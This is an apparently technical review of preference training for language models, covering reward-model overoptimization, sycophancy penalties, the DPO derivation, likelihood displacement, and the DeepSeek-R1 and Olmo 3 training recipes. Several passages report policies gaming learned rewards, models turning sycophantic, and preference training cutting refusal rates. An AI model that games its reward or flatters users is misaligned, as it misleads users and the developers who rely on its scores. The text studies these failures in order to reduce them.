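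Ensembles of reward models have been a popular and partly successful remedy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies of them. According to the studies' titles, ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization" and "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods without a separate reward model, correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

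Sharma and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce sycophancy. Before the reward model scored a conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n sampling then produced less sycophancy than with the unmodified reward model, but there was room for much more improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, when choosing among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. An ideal judge that always picks a truthful answer if there is one would still end up with a sycophantic answer about 25 percent of the time.

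Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right amount keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the example with β = 1, subtracting 0.85 points brings agreement back from 37 to 20 percent. They did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method requires a program that reliably recognizes agreement, and a policy could also learn to exploit that program's errors.

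Another proposal is to give the reward model the policy's internal activations and update the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper bases its method on the finding that the policy's activations differed clearly between eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. Sixteen answers are little evidence that the difference would appear with other kinds of errors.

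*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both limiting how far the policy moves and changing the reward, because less optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a better reward can still fail if optimized hard enough. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, doesn't use a learned reward. It gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, and it drops the KL penalty so that the policy can move far from its starting point. This method requires questions with answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, so it wouldn't have helped with the conversations in which GPT-4o encouraged people's anger or doubts.

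## Direct preference optimization, 2023

When reward is maximized with a KL penalty, the best policy has an exact formula, which Shapira and colleagues used to explain when sycophancy grows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss much like the one for fitting a reward model. It needs no reinforcement learning, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

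### From the best policy to the loss

In ordinary RLHF, the policy π maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward of answer y to prompt x, ρ is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Define another policy by

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

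r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The formula is hard to use as it stands, because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ possible texts of 48 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β ln Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. DPO puts the policy it is training in the place of π* and minimizes

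loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(better|x) / ρ(better|x)) − β ln(π(worse|x) / ρ(worse|x)))

Here σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's loss, and β ln(π/ρ) is the policy's *implied reward* for an answer.

In theory, dropping β ln Z(x) loses no generality, because adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent in this sense to one defined by some policy.

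The earlier example with two continuations confirms this. B scored 1 point more than A, and the best policy for β = 0.5 raised B's share from 20 to 65 percent. The implied rewards are 0.5 × ln(0.65/0.20) = 0.59 for B and 0.5 × ln(0.35/0.80) = −0.41 for A, again a gap of 1.

### One preferred and one rejected answer

Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 2 percent to the answer a person preferred and 4 percent to the one they rejected, and β is 0.5.

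| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap in implied reward | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 4% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Probabilities swapped | 4% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Both lower | 1% | 0.25% | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero, even though the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. The implied reward measures only how much an answer's probability has changed since then.

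Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a force of

β × σ(implied reward of worse answer − implied reward of better answer)

The second factor is the predicted probability of the wrong choice, which also appears when training a separate reward model. It is 0.50 at the start and 0.33 after the swap. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

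In the last row of the table, the preferred answer is only half as likely as before, yet the loss is the lowest of the three. This is because the loss depends only on the gap, and the rejected answer has become 16 times less likely. Other answers, which nobody compared, have gained the probability that these two lost.

### Why both probabilities can fall

This happens often in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called it *likelihood displacement* and reproduced it even with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 percent to as little as 1 percent, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes"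 fell from 99 to 3 percent, but the answers that became more likely were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

The cause is the way a language model scores each token, which is to multiply its current embedding by a list of weights for that token. Suppose only one number in the embedding matters, and its weights are −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never" (invented values). To favour "No" over "Never", training moves that number in the direction of the difference between their weights, 2 − 3 = −1. Changing the number by −1 lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, so the gap grows as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2, because "No" and "Never" have so much in common that the difference between them points towards the opposite answer.

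Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues used direct preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They measure the similarity of two answers by adding up the model's embeddings along each one:

similarity = (sum for preferred) · (sum for rejected) − ‖sum for preferred‖²

Removing the pairs with the highest values prevented the fall in refusals. It worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

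But a falling probability isn't always a bad sign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers are roughly what it would write. The average of ln(π/ρ) over them is then about −KL(ρ, π), which is zero when the policy matches the reference model and negative otherwise, so it has to fall as soon as the policy moves away. In the experiments, answer quality at first improved as this average fell and only later got worse.

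### Sentiment, summaries and dialogue

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, a version of GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the comparisons and the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It also did better than PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so PPO's shortfall on this task can't be due only to errors in a learned reward model.

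The second task used Reddit posts and the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization study. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. Both figures are for a *temperature* of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the untuned model, while DPO's declined much less. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO.

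GPT-4 seems to have been an adequate judge, since it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. The PPO policy may have been a weak baseline. OpenAI's PPO policy of similar size had won about 70 percent of its comparisons with human-written summaries, although OpenAI's trained labelers judged those comparisons.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 of Anthropic's conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. They had no working PPO policy to compare with, because the public one they tried never did better than untuned Pythia. As a rough substitute, they used the best of 128 answers, picked by a reward model. DPO matched or beat it with far less computation per answer. This makes DPO a practical method for dialogue, but it doesn't show how DPO would compare with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

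### DPO and PPO on the same data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods under more controlled conditions. They trained Tülu 2, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, with each method on the same five sets of comparisons. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons and took the prompts from the same set. They tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points out of 100.

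| Source of comparisons | Overall | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback (ratings by GPT-4) | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Average | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

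PPO was slightly ahead overall on all five. Its advantage in coding was consistent, while nearly all of its advantage in safety came from Chatbot Arena, whose voters apparently favoured more toxic answers. DPO was usually more truthful. PPO also gained 1.3 points on reasoning, perhaps because its policies were far more likely to write out their steps.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's overall scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 data sets. PPO takes more computation than DPO because it requires training a reward model and a value function and generating text throughout training. Enlarging the reward model to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's accuracy on school maths problems from 53 to 58 percent but its overall score by only 0.6 points.

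Any advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO is puzzling, since both methods learn from the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) explains it by a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that in many tasks recognizing a good answer is simpler than writing one. A reward model has to learn only the simpler skill. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

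### Why the implied reward generalizes differently

A DPO policy can also serve as a reward model, ranking answers by their implied reward. Several groups had found that it ranks new answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the reason by training both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting model.

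They first tested whether an implied reward is worse because the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The task was to tell whether a list of points describes a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Such a trip is easy to check but hard to find. The implied reward was right on 99.3 percent of new pairs and the separate reward model on 98.0 percent, yet the policy produced no correct trips. The formula allows this because raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to one in 100 million increases its implied reward by β ln 10, but the policy will still almost never write it.

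This result leaves open the explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which concerns how well the trained policies write, but the difference in ranking accuracy needs another cause. Razin and colleagues trace it to the implied reward's dependence on the exact words of an answer. When training raises a separate reward model's score for "I agree", it also raises the scores of texts with similar embeddings, including "That's my view too". The implied reward depends instead on the probabilities of particular tokens. Because these probabilities sum to one at each position, making one phrase more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely.

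To test this, the researchers wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained several models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still right every time, while the implied rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time.

The difference was smaller with ordinary data. The researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured their average accuracy:

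| Test comparisons | Separate reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implied reward did better on mathematics and code, so it doesn't always generalize worse. The researchers don't explain this result. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a policy writes. In the scaling experiments with direct methods, the accuracy of DPO's implied reward was almost unrelated to the quality of the answers.

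### Fixed comparisons and fresh answers

In its usual form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by a different model. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. But the policy changes during training, and the loss contains no term for the new answers the policy would write. If the policy starts to favour an answer that nobody compared, as with "Yes" in the example above, nothing in the data corrects it. With PPO, the policy would generate that answer during training and the reward model would score it.

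Ivison and colleagues suggest that training on fixed answers limits DPO's exploration, though they did not test this separately. In their comparison, PPO generated new answers during training but received no new human judgments, since its reward models learned from the same fixed data as DPO. PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. Adding such prompts helped when they resembled the test, for example in mathematics, but made little or no difference to overall performance.

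The tenfold saving reported by Asghari and colleagues suggests that fresh judgments may be more useful, although their offline version wasn't DPO and differed in more than timing. DPO can also use fresh answers if the current model writes both answers in each pair and people or a program compare them. If that program is a reward model, DPO replaces the reinforcement learning but not the reward model.

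### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline late in their dialogue training and asked whether it was overoptimization. Rafailov and Finn then took part in a larger study of the question, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. It trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

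As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked after training on only a quarter of the comparisons. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, and the largest was more robust. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence.

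This happens even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. The study attributes it to the loss, which fixes only the gap between the answers in each pair, so many policies with the same gaps write very different texts. Neither the loss nor the implied reward's accuracy reliably predicted the win rate, so a developer has to evaluate the model's answers to know when to stop training.

DPO also controls the distance from the reference model less firmly than its derivation suggests. If only one person judges each pair, every pair looks unanimous, and the Bradley-Terry loss then has no best gap. The other two losses in the study treat large gaps differently. For a gap g in implied reward, they are

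SLiC: max(0, 1 − g)

IPO: (g − 1)²

At a gap of 3, DPO's loss is 0.05 and still falls as the gap grows. SLiC's loss is zero once the gap reaches 1, as with the margin in APRIL. IPO's loss is 4, and reducing it narrows the gap. IPO stayed closest to the reference model and overoptimized least, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

Other variants change the penalty. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust β for each pair. Their program mixes the outputs of the policy and the reference model to estimate how a slightly weaker or stronger penalty would affect how well the two answers are separated. It then moves β in the direction that separates them better. They report better results on chatbot benchmarks than most variants that change the loss. An older variant, TR-DPO, periodically replaces the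 reference model with the current policy.

### Contrastive preference learning

DPO's derivation works for text because both answers follow the same prompt. A robot takes many actions in a segment, and two segments usually start in different situations, so the normalizing terms wouldn't cancel. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) solved this by changing the assumption about what people judge. The method draws on earlier work on preferences in control tasks by Knox and Sadigh, who were also coauthors of the paper.

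They assume that people judge a segment by its regret, or distance from optimal behaviour, as Knox and colleagues had proposed. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and neither of two segments shows it arriving. Summed rewards predict a tie even if the robot moves towards the goal in the first segment and away from it in the second, whereas regret predicts that people will choose the first.

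Regret depends on the optimal policy, so Hejna and colleagues learn that policy directly. Let A*(s, a) be the optimal advantage, which measures how action a in situation s compares with acting optimally. If the agent also earns an entropy bonus of strength α, a known result says that the optimal policy satisfies

A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s)

The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, so the log-probabilities of its actions are all the program needs:

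P(first preferred) = σ(α × [sum of γᵗ ln π(a|s) over first − sum of γᵗ ln π(a|s) over second])

The factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later steps count less. Training adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices. No normalizing sum remains, because the probabilities of all actions in a situation already add up to 1. This also removes the arbitrary constant in the reward.

For example, suppose two segments have two actions each, and α and γ equal 1. If the policy gives the actions in the first segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those in the second 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.40 and 0.05. The odds are 8 to 1, so the predicted preference for the first segment is 0.89. A version of this loss with a reference model reduces to DPO when each segment is a single action and both start from the same situation.

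With limited data, the policy can fit the comparisons while giving high probability to unrecorded actions, much as in likelihood displacement. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of both segments by the same factor then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

They tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat a reward model followed by offline reinforcement learning in five of the six tasks. When the policies saw camera images instead of exact positions, the two methods were about equal on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning was 1.6 times as fast and needed less than a quarter of the parameters, because it trains only a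 policy. However, the labels were synthetic and based on regret, which matched the method's central assumption.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on this assumption. Hejna and colleagues ran one small test with human labels, using 100 or 500 comparisons for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. Their method beat the reward-model baseline on three datasets and did much worse on the fourth, scoring 48 compared with 72. They suspect that the fourth dataset's labels did not follow regret, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. To learn from so few labels, they also had to train a separate network to predict people's choices and use it to label more comparisons. That network scores whole segments and gives no reward for single steps, but it is still a learned model of which behaviour people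 prefer.

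## Preference training in language models of 2025 and 2026

DPO removed the separate reward model. Developers also train language models without preferences, on questions whose answers a program can check. If the answer to a maths problem is 12, the program checks whether the model wrote 12. Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and DAPO is one example.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in detail how checkable rewards and learned preferences can work together. It covers two models built from the same pretrained 671-billion-parameter network. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero only on checkable rewards, and also used reward models to train DeepSeek-R1.

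### An answer key instead of a reward model

R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model received a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer. A program gave it 1 point if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if not. For coding problems, the program ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward scored the format, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

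The learning algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), is a version of PPO without a value function. A value function would have to predict the final reward from a half-written answer, which is difficult when the model may still change its mind, and it is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO instead has the policy write 16 answers to each question and compares them with each other:

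advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single correct answer among 16 would have an advantage of 3.87, so rare successes get more weight. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the policy.

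The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked and corrected its own work, although the training did not specifically reward this.

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a weak KL penalty, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move very far from where it started, which would have risked overoptimization with a learned reward. They had seen policies exploit reward models in large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have been expensive, so they used none for reasoning.

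An answer key only works for some questions, even in mathematics. The researchers left out proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the same answer.

### The last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1

R1 was meant to fix these problems and to handle ordinary requests as well. Its training had four stages:

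1. The pretrained model learned to imitate thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. These were answers by R1-Zero that people and a language model had rewritten.
2. The model trained on checkable rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model again, this time on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly correct answers from the stage 2 model. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
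4. The model trained on checkable rewards for another 1,700 steps. General requests and learned reward models entered only in the last 400.

The language reward in stage 2 was the share of words in the right language, so it was a hand-made feature much like those in the driving studies. This reward slightly lowered coding performance, but Guo and colleagues kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

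Stage 4 used two reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons, about as many as OpenAI had collected for summaries in 2020. It scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and received only that set's reward. This avoids balancing the two goals on a single prompt, but the response to a risky request with a legitimate purpose is scored on only one of them.

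The researchers kept this part short because, in a run with the helpfulness reward model, the learned score had kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, another case of overoptimization. They could see the decline because programming performance could be checked separately from the learned score. A similar decline in the quality of the model's poems would have been much harder to notice.

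The table shows how scores changed from stage to stage. In the last two rows, a version of GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (% of format instructions followed) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
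| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% preferred) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (score out of 100) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 4 added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but only 1.7 on AIME. The learned preferences probably account for much of the gain on open-ended requests, but Guo and colleagues report no run of stage 4 without the reward models, and the general prompts were introduced at the same time. The programming rating also rose by 283 points in this stage, so the checkable rewards were still having an effect, although Guo and colleagues call this improvement marginal.

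The choice of judge is another reason for caution. A language model made the comparisons for the helpfulness reward model, using a prompt in ArenaHard's format. R1 was therefore trained on one language model's judgments and then evaluated by another, in one case with much the same instructions. Human voters on Chatbot Arena did rank R1 joint first with two other models in January 2025, after the website had corrected for style. But this ranking reflects all of R1's training, not just the last 400 steps.

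### Comparisons made by language models

Replacing human judges with a language model goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022). For Anthropic's earlier assistant, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two replies. In the new method, a language model made the harmlessness comparisons by following principles written by people.

DeepSeek used its general chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, to judge its 66,000 comparisons. It instructed the model to answer each question itself first, then look for mistakes in the two answers and consider how helpful, relevant and concise they were. The model then gave one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one answer, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other.

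Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked for four verdicts on each pair, with the order chosen at random, and averaged them. They kept only pairs with an average difference of more than 1. They don't give the scale, but if "slightly better" counts as 1 point and "significantly better" as 2, a pair with four verdicts of "slightly better" would be excluded. They also matched the overall length of the preferred and rejected answers so the reward model couldn't use length as a shortcut.

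These steps remove a lot of noise, but the reward model learns nothing from close comparisons. It can also pick up DeepSeek-V3's other preferences, including ones the instructions don't mention.

Some comparisons don't need a judge. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) present a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, developed by the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. They published all the data, code and intermediate versions. For preference training, they use DPO with *delta learning*, in which a strong model writes the preferred answer and a weak one writes the rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one version, in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the preferred answers in 125,000 pairs and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the rejected answers.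 A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

Like the automatic labels in the 2018 Atari experiments, delta learning assumes that one side of each pair is always better. A model with 32 billion parameters will almost always write a better answer than one with 0.6 billion, so wrong labels should be rare. But the two models' answers also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and DPO doesn't separate those differences from differences in quality.

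This may explain a result in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the delta-learning pairs. The later stage of training with checkable rewards did not remove the sycophancy, perhaps because few of its questions gave the model a chance to flatter anyone.

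### Where preferences enter four recipes

Ettinger and colleagues trained several versions of Olmo 3. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, like R1-Zero, skips the first two stages.

| Model | Preference method and stage | Source of comparisons | Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards | Preference data published |
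|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | None | All of the training after pretraining | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two reward models, in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | DeepSeek-V3 for helpfulness; for safety, labels on single answers, with the labeler not specified | Stages 2 and 4 | No, only the number of examples |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | DPO, after supervised fine-tuning | Pairs of answers by a strong and a weak model; one version also uses pairs judged by a GPT model | Last stage, extended to general chat | Yes |
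| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | None | None | All of the training after pretraining | Not applicable |

Olmo 3 uses DPO for more than making answers pleasant. Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO improved the Think model's reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning achieved and prepared the model for reinforcement learning. For the Instruct model, they also used DPO to encourage short answers by controlling the length of the texts in the preference pairs. Everything after pretraining took about 9 of the 56 days needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Think model.

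*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes earlier models in the same family, which also went through DPO and then trained on checkable rewards. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions used PPO for this last stage. The 32-billion-parameter version used GRPO and so no longer needed a reward model there. Since a program already supplied the rewards, the reward model had presumably served only to initialize PPO's value function, as it did in OpenAI's summarization work.

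Developers who are unusually open about their methods published all of these recipes in 2025. The recipes are weak evidence of how companies train commercial models that they describe in less detail, or of how anyone trains models released since.

### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs a number. If it gives a poor essay 8 points, nobody can see why, and running it again gives the same 8. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. It writes principles for judging the answers to a question, critiques each answer against them, and then scores each from 1 to 10. Constitutional AI also used written principles, but people wrote those in advance, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes new ones for each question.

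The researchers started from Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters and trained it in two steps. In the first, the model wrote several assessments of each set of answers, and the researchers discarded any assessment that gave the highest score to the wrong answer. They also discarded questions on which every assessment was right, because these were too easy. They then trained the model to imitate the remaining assessments. In the second step, they trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best and −1 otherwise.

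The second step treats a comparison as a question whose answer a program can check. The program can check whether the reward model's answer matches the label, but not whether the label is right. Preferences still determine what the reward model learns, but the training method is now the same kind of reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero on mathematics.

Because the model writes a different assessment each time, its scores can also be added up over several assessments, as a form of voting. Suppose it assesses answers A and B three times and gives them 7 and 7, 8 and 6, and 6 and 7. One assessment is a tie and the other two disagree, but A wins on total score, 21 to 20. Liu and colleagues add up to 32 such assessments. They also trained a small extra reward model, the *meta* reward model, to judge the assessments so that they could count only the better half.

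The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same Gemma model and trained on all the compatible data. The scores are percentages on four test sets.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, correct answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
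| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| The same, with the meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Writing assessments and voting raised the average by about 4 points, and the final version scored slightly above GPT-4o (71.3). But the Bradley-Terry model did better on both parts of PPE, including the part where answers are either right or wrong. The advantage of written assessments seems to be that they work reasonably well across many kinds of question, even though they are not always more accurate.

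The principles seem to matter, since the score for a single assessment fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. In an earlier test, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma principles it had written itself, which raised its accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions from 59.1 to 64.0 percent. Its accuracy reached 68.0 percent with a filtered set of principles written by GPT-4o. The last figure is probably too high, because the filter kept the principles that had led to the right answer.

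More reasoning does not always make a model a better judge. On a sample of 300 questions, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a smaller model that had only gone through the first step of this training. Liu and colleagues left training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to later work, so its higher scores don't show that it would be harder to exploit. DeepSeek-GRM also takes a lot of compute, since it has to write out each of the 32 assessments.

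### Rubrics

DeepSeek-GRM can combine its principles however it likes. A *rubric* is stricter, because it splits the judgment into named criteria, which often have weights:

score = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is a language model's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how well the answer meets it. Suppose someone asks for a report on whether a town should replace its gas boilers with heat pumps. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to comparing running costs, 3 to using data from cold winters and 2 to explaining technical terms. A report that compares running costs and explains its terms but has no winter data scores 0.7. One that uses winter data and explains its terms but doesn't compare running costs scores 0.5.

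This is partly a return to the rewards of 2012 and 2017, which were weighted sums of named features. A person can read the weights and see why one report scored higher than another. For the earlier rewards, an engineer had to turn each feature into a formula over measurements, which is easy for a car's speed but practically impossible for "explains technical terms". A language model can judge such a criterion directly, and the criteria can change with every question.

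Rubrics also have some of the old weaknesses. If the rubric doesn't mention accuracy, a report full of invented figures can still get a perfect score. The language model can also misjudge a criterion, and training on the rubric rewards the policy for exploiting such errors.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports, one for each question. The model learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the rubric's scores agree with human preferences between reports. The people who compare reports don't have to explain their choices, because the model has to find criteria that account for them.

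Rubrics written for each question were more accurate on held-out preferences than general rubrics that people had written for all questions. With the preference reward alone, two versions of the method gave the preferred report the higher score in 64.6 and 64.8 percent of pairs. Adding rewards for correct format and for a language model's evaluation of the rubric gave the highest accuracy, by a small margin.

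An accuracy of 65 percent is not high when guessing gives 50. The score gap between the preferred and rejected reports was also small, averaging 0.36 and 0.38 of its standard deviation in the two versions. If the gaps are normally distributed, an average of 0.38 implies that the preferred report should score higher 65 percent of the time, which matches the measured accuracy. People may disagree so much about long reports that no rubric could do much better, but a policy trained on these rubrics would still often receive the wrong signal.

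### How well tests of reward models predict results

Training a policy on every candidate reward model would take a lot of compute, so developers first compare reward models on fixed test sets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such set, with 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which are real user requests that no earlier test had used. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer among four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. In one part, several answers are equally good. If the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, the model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above any wrong answer.

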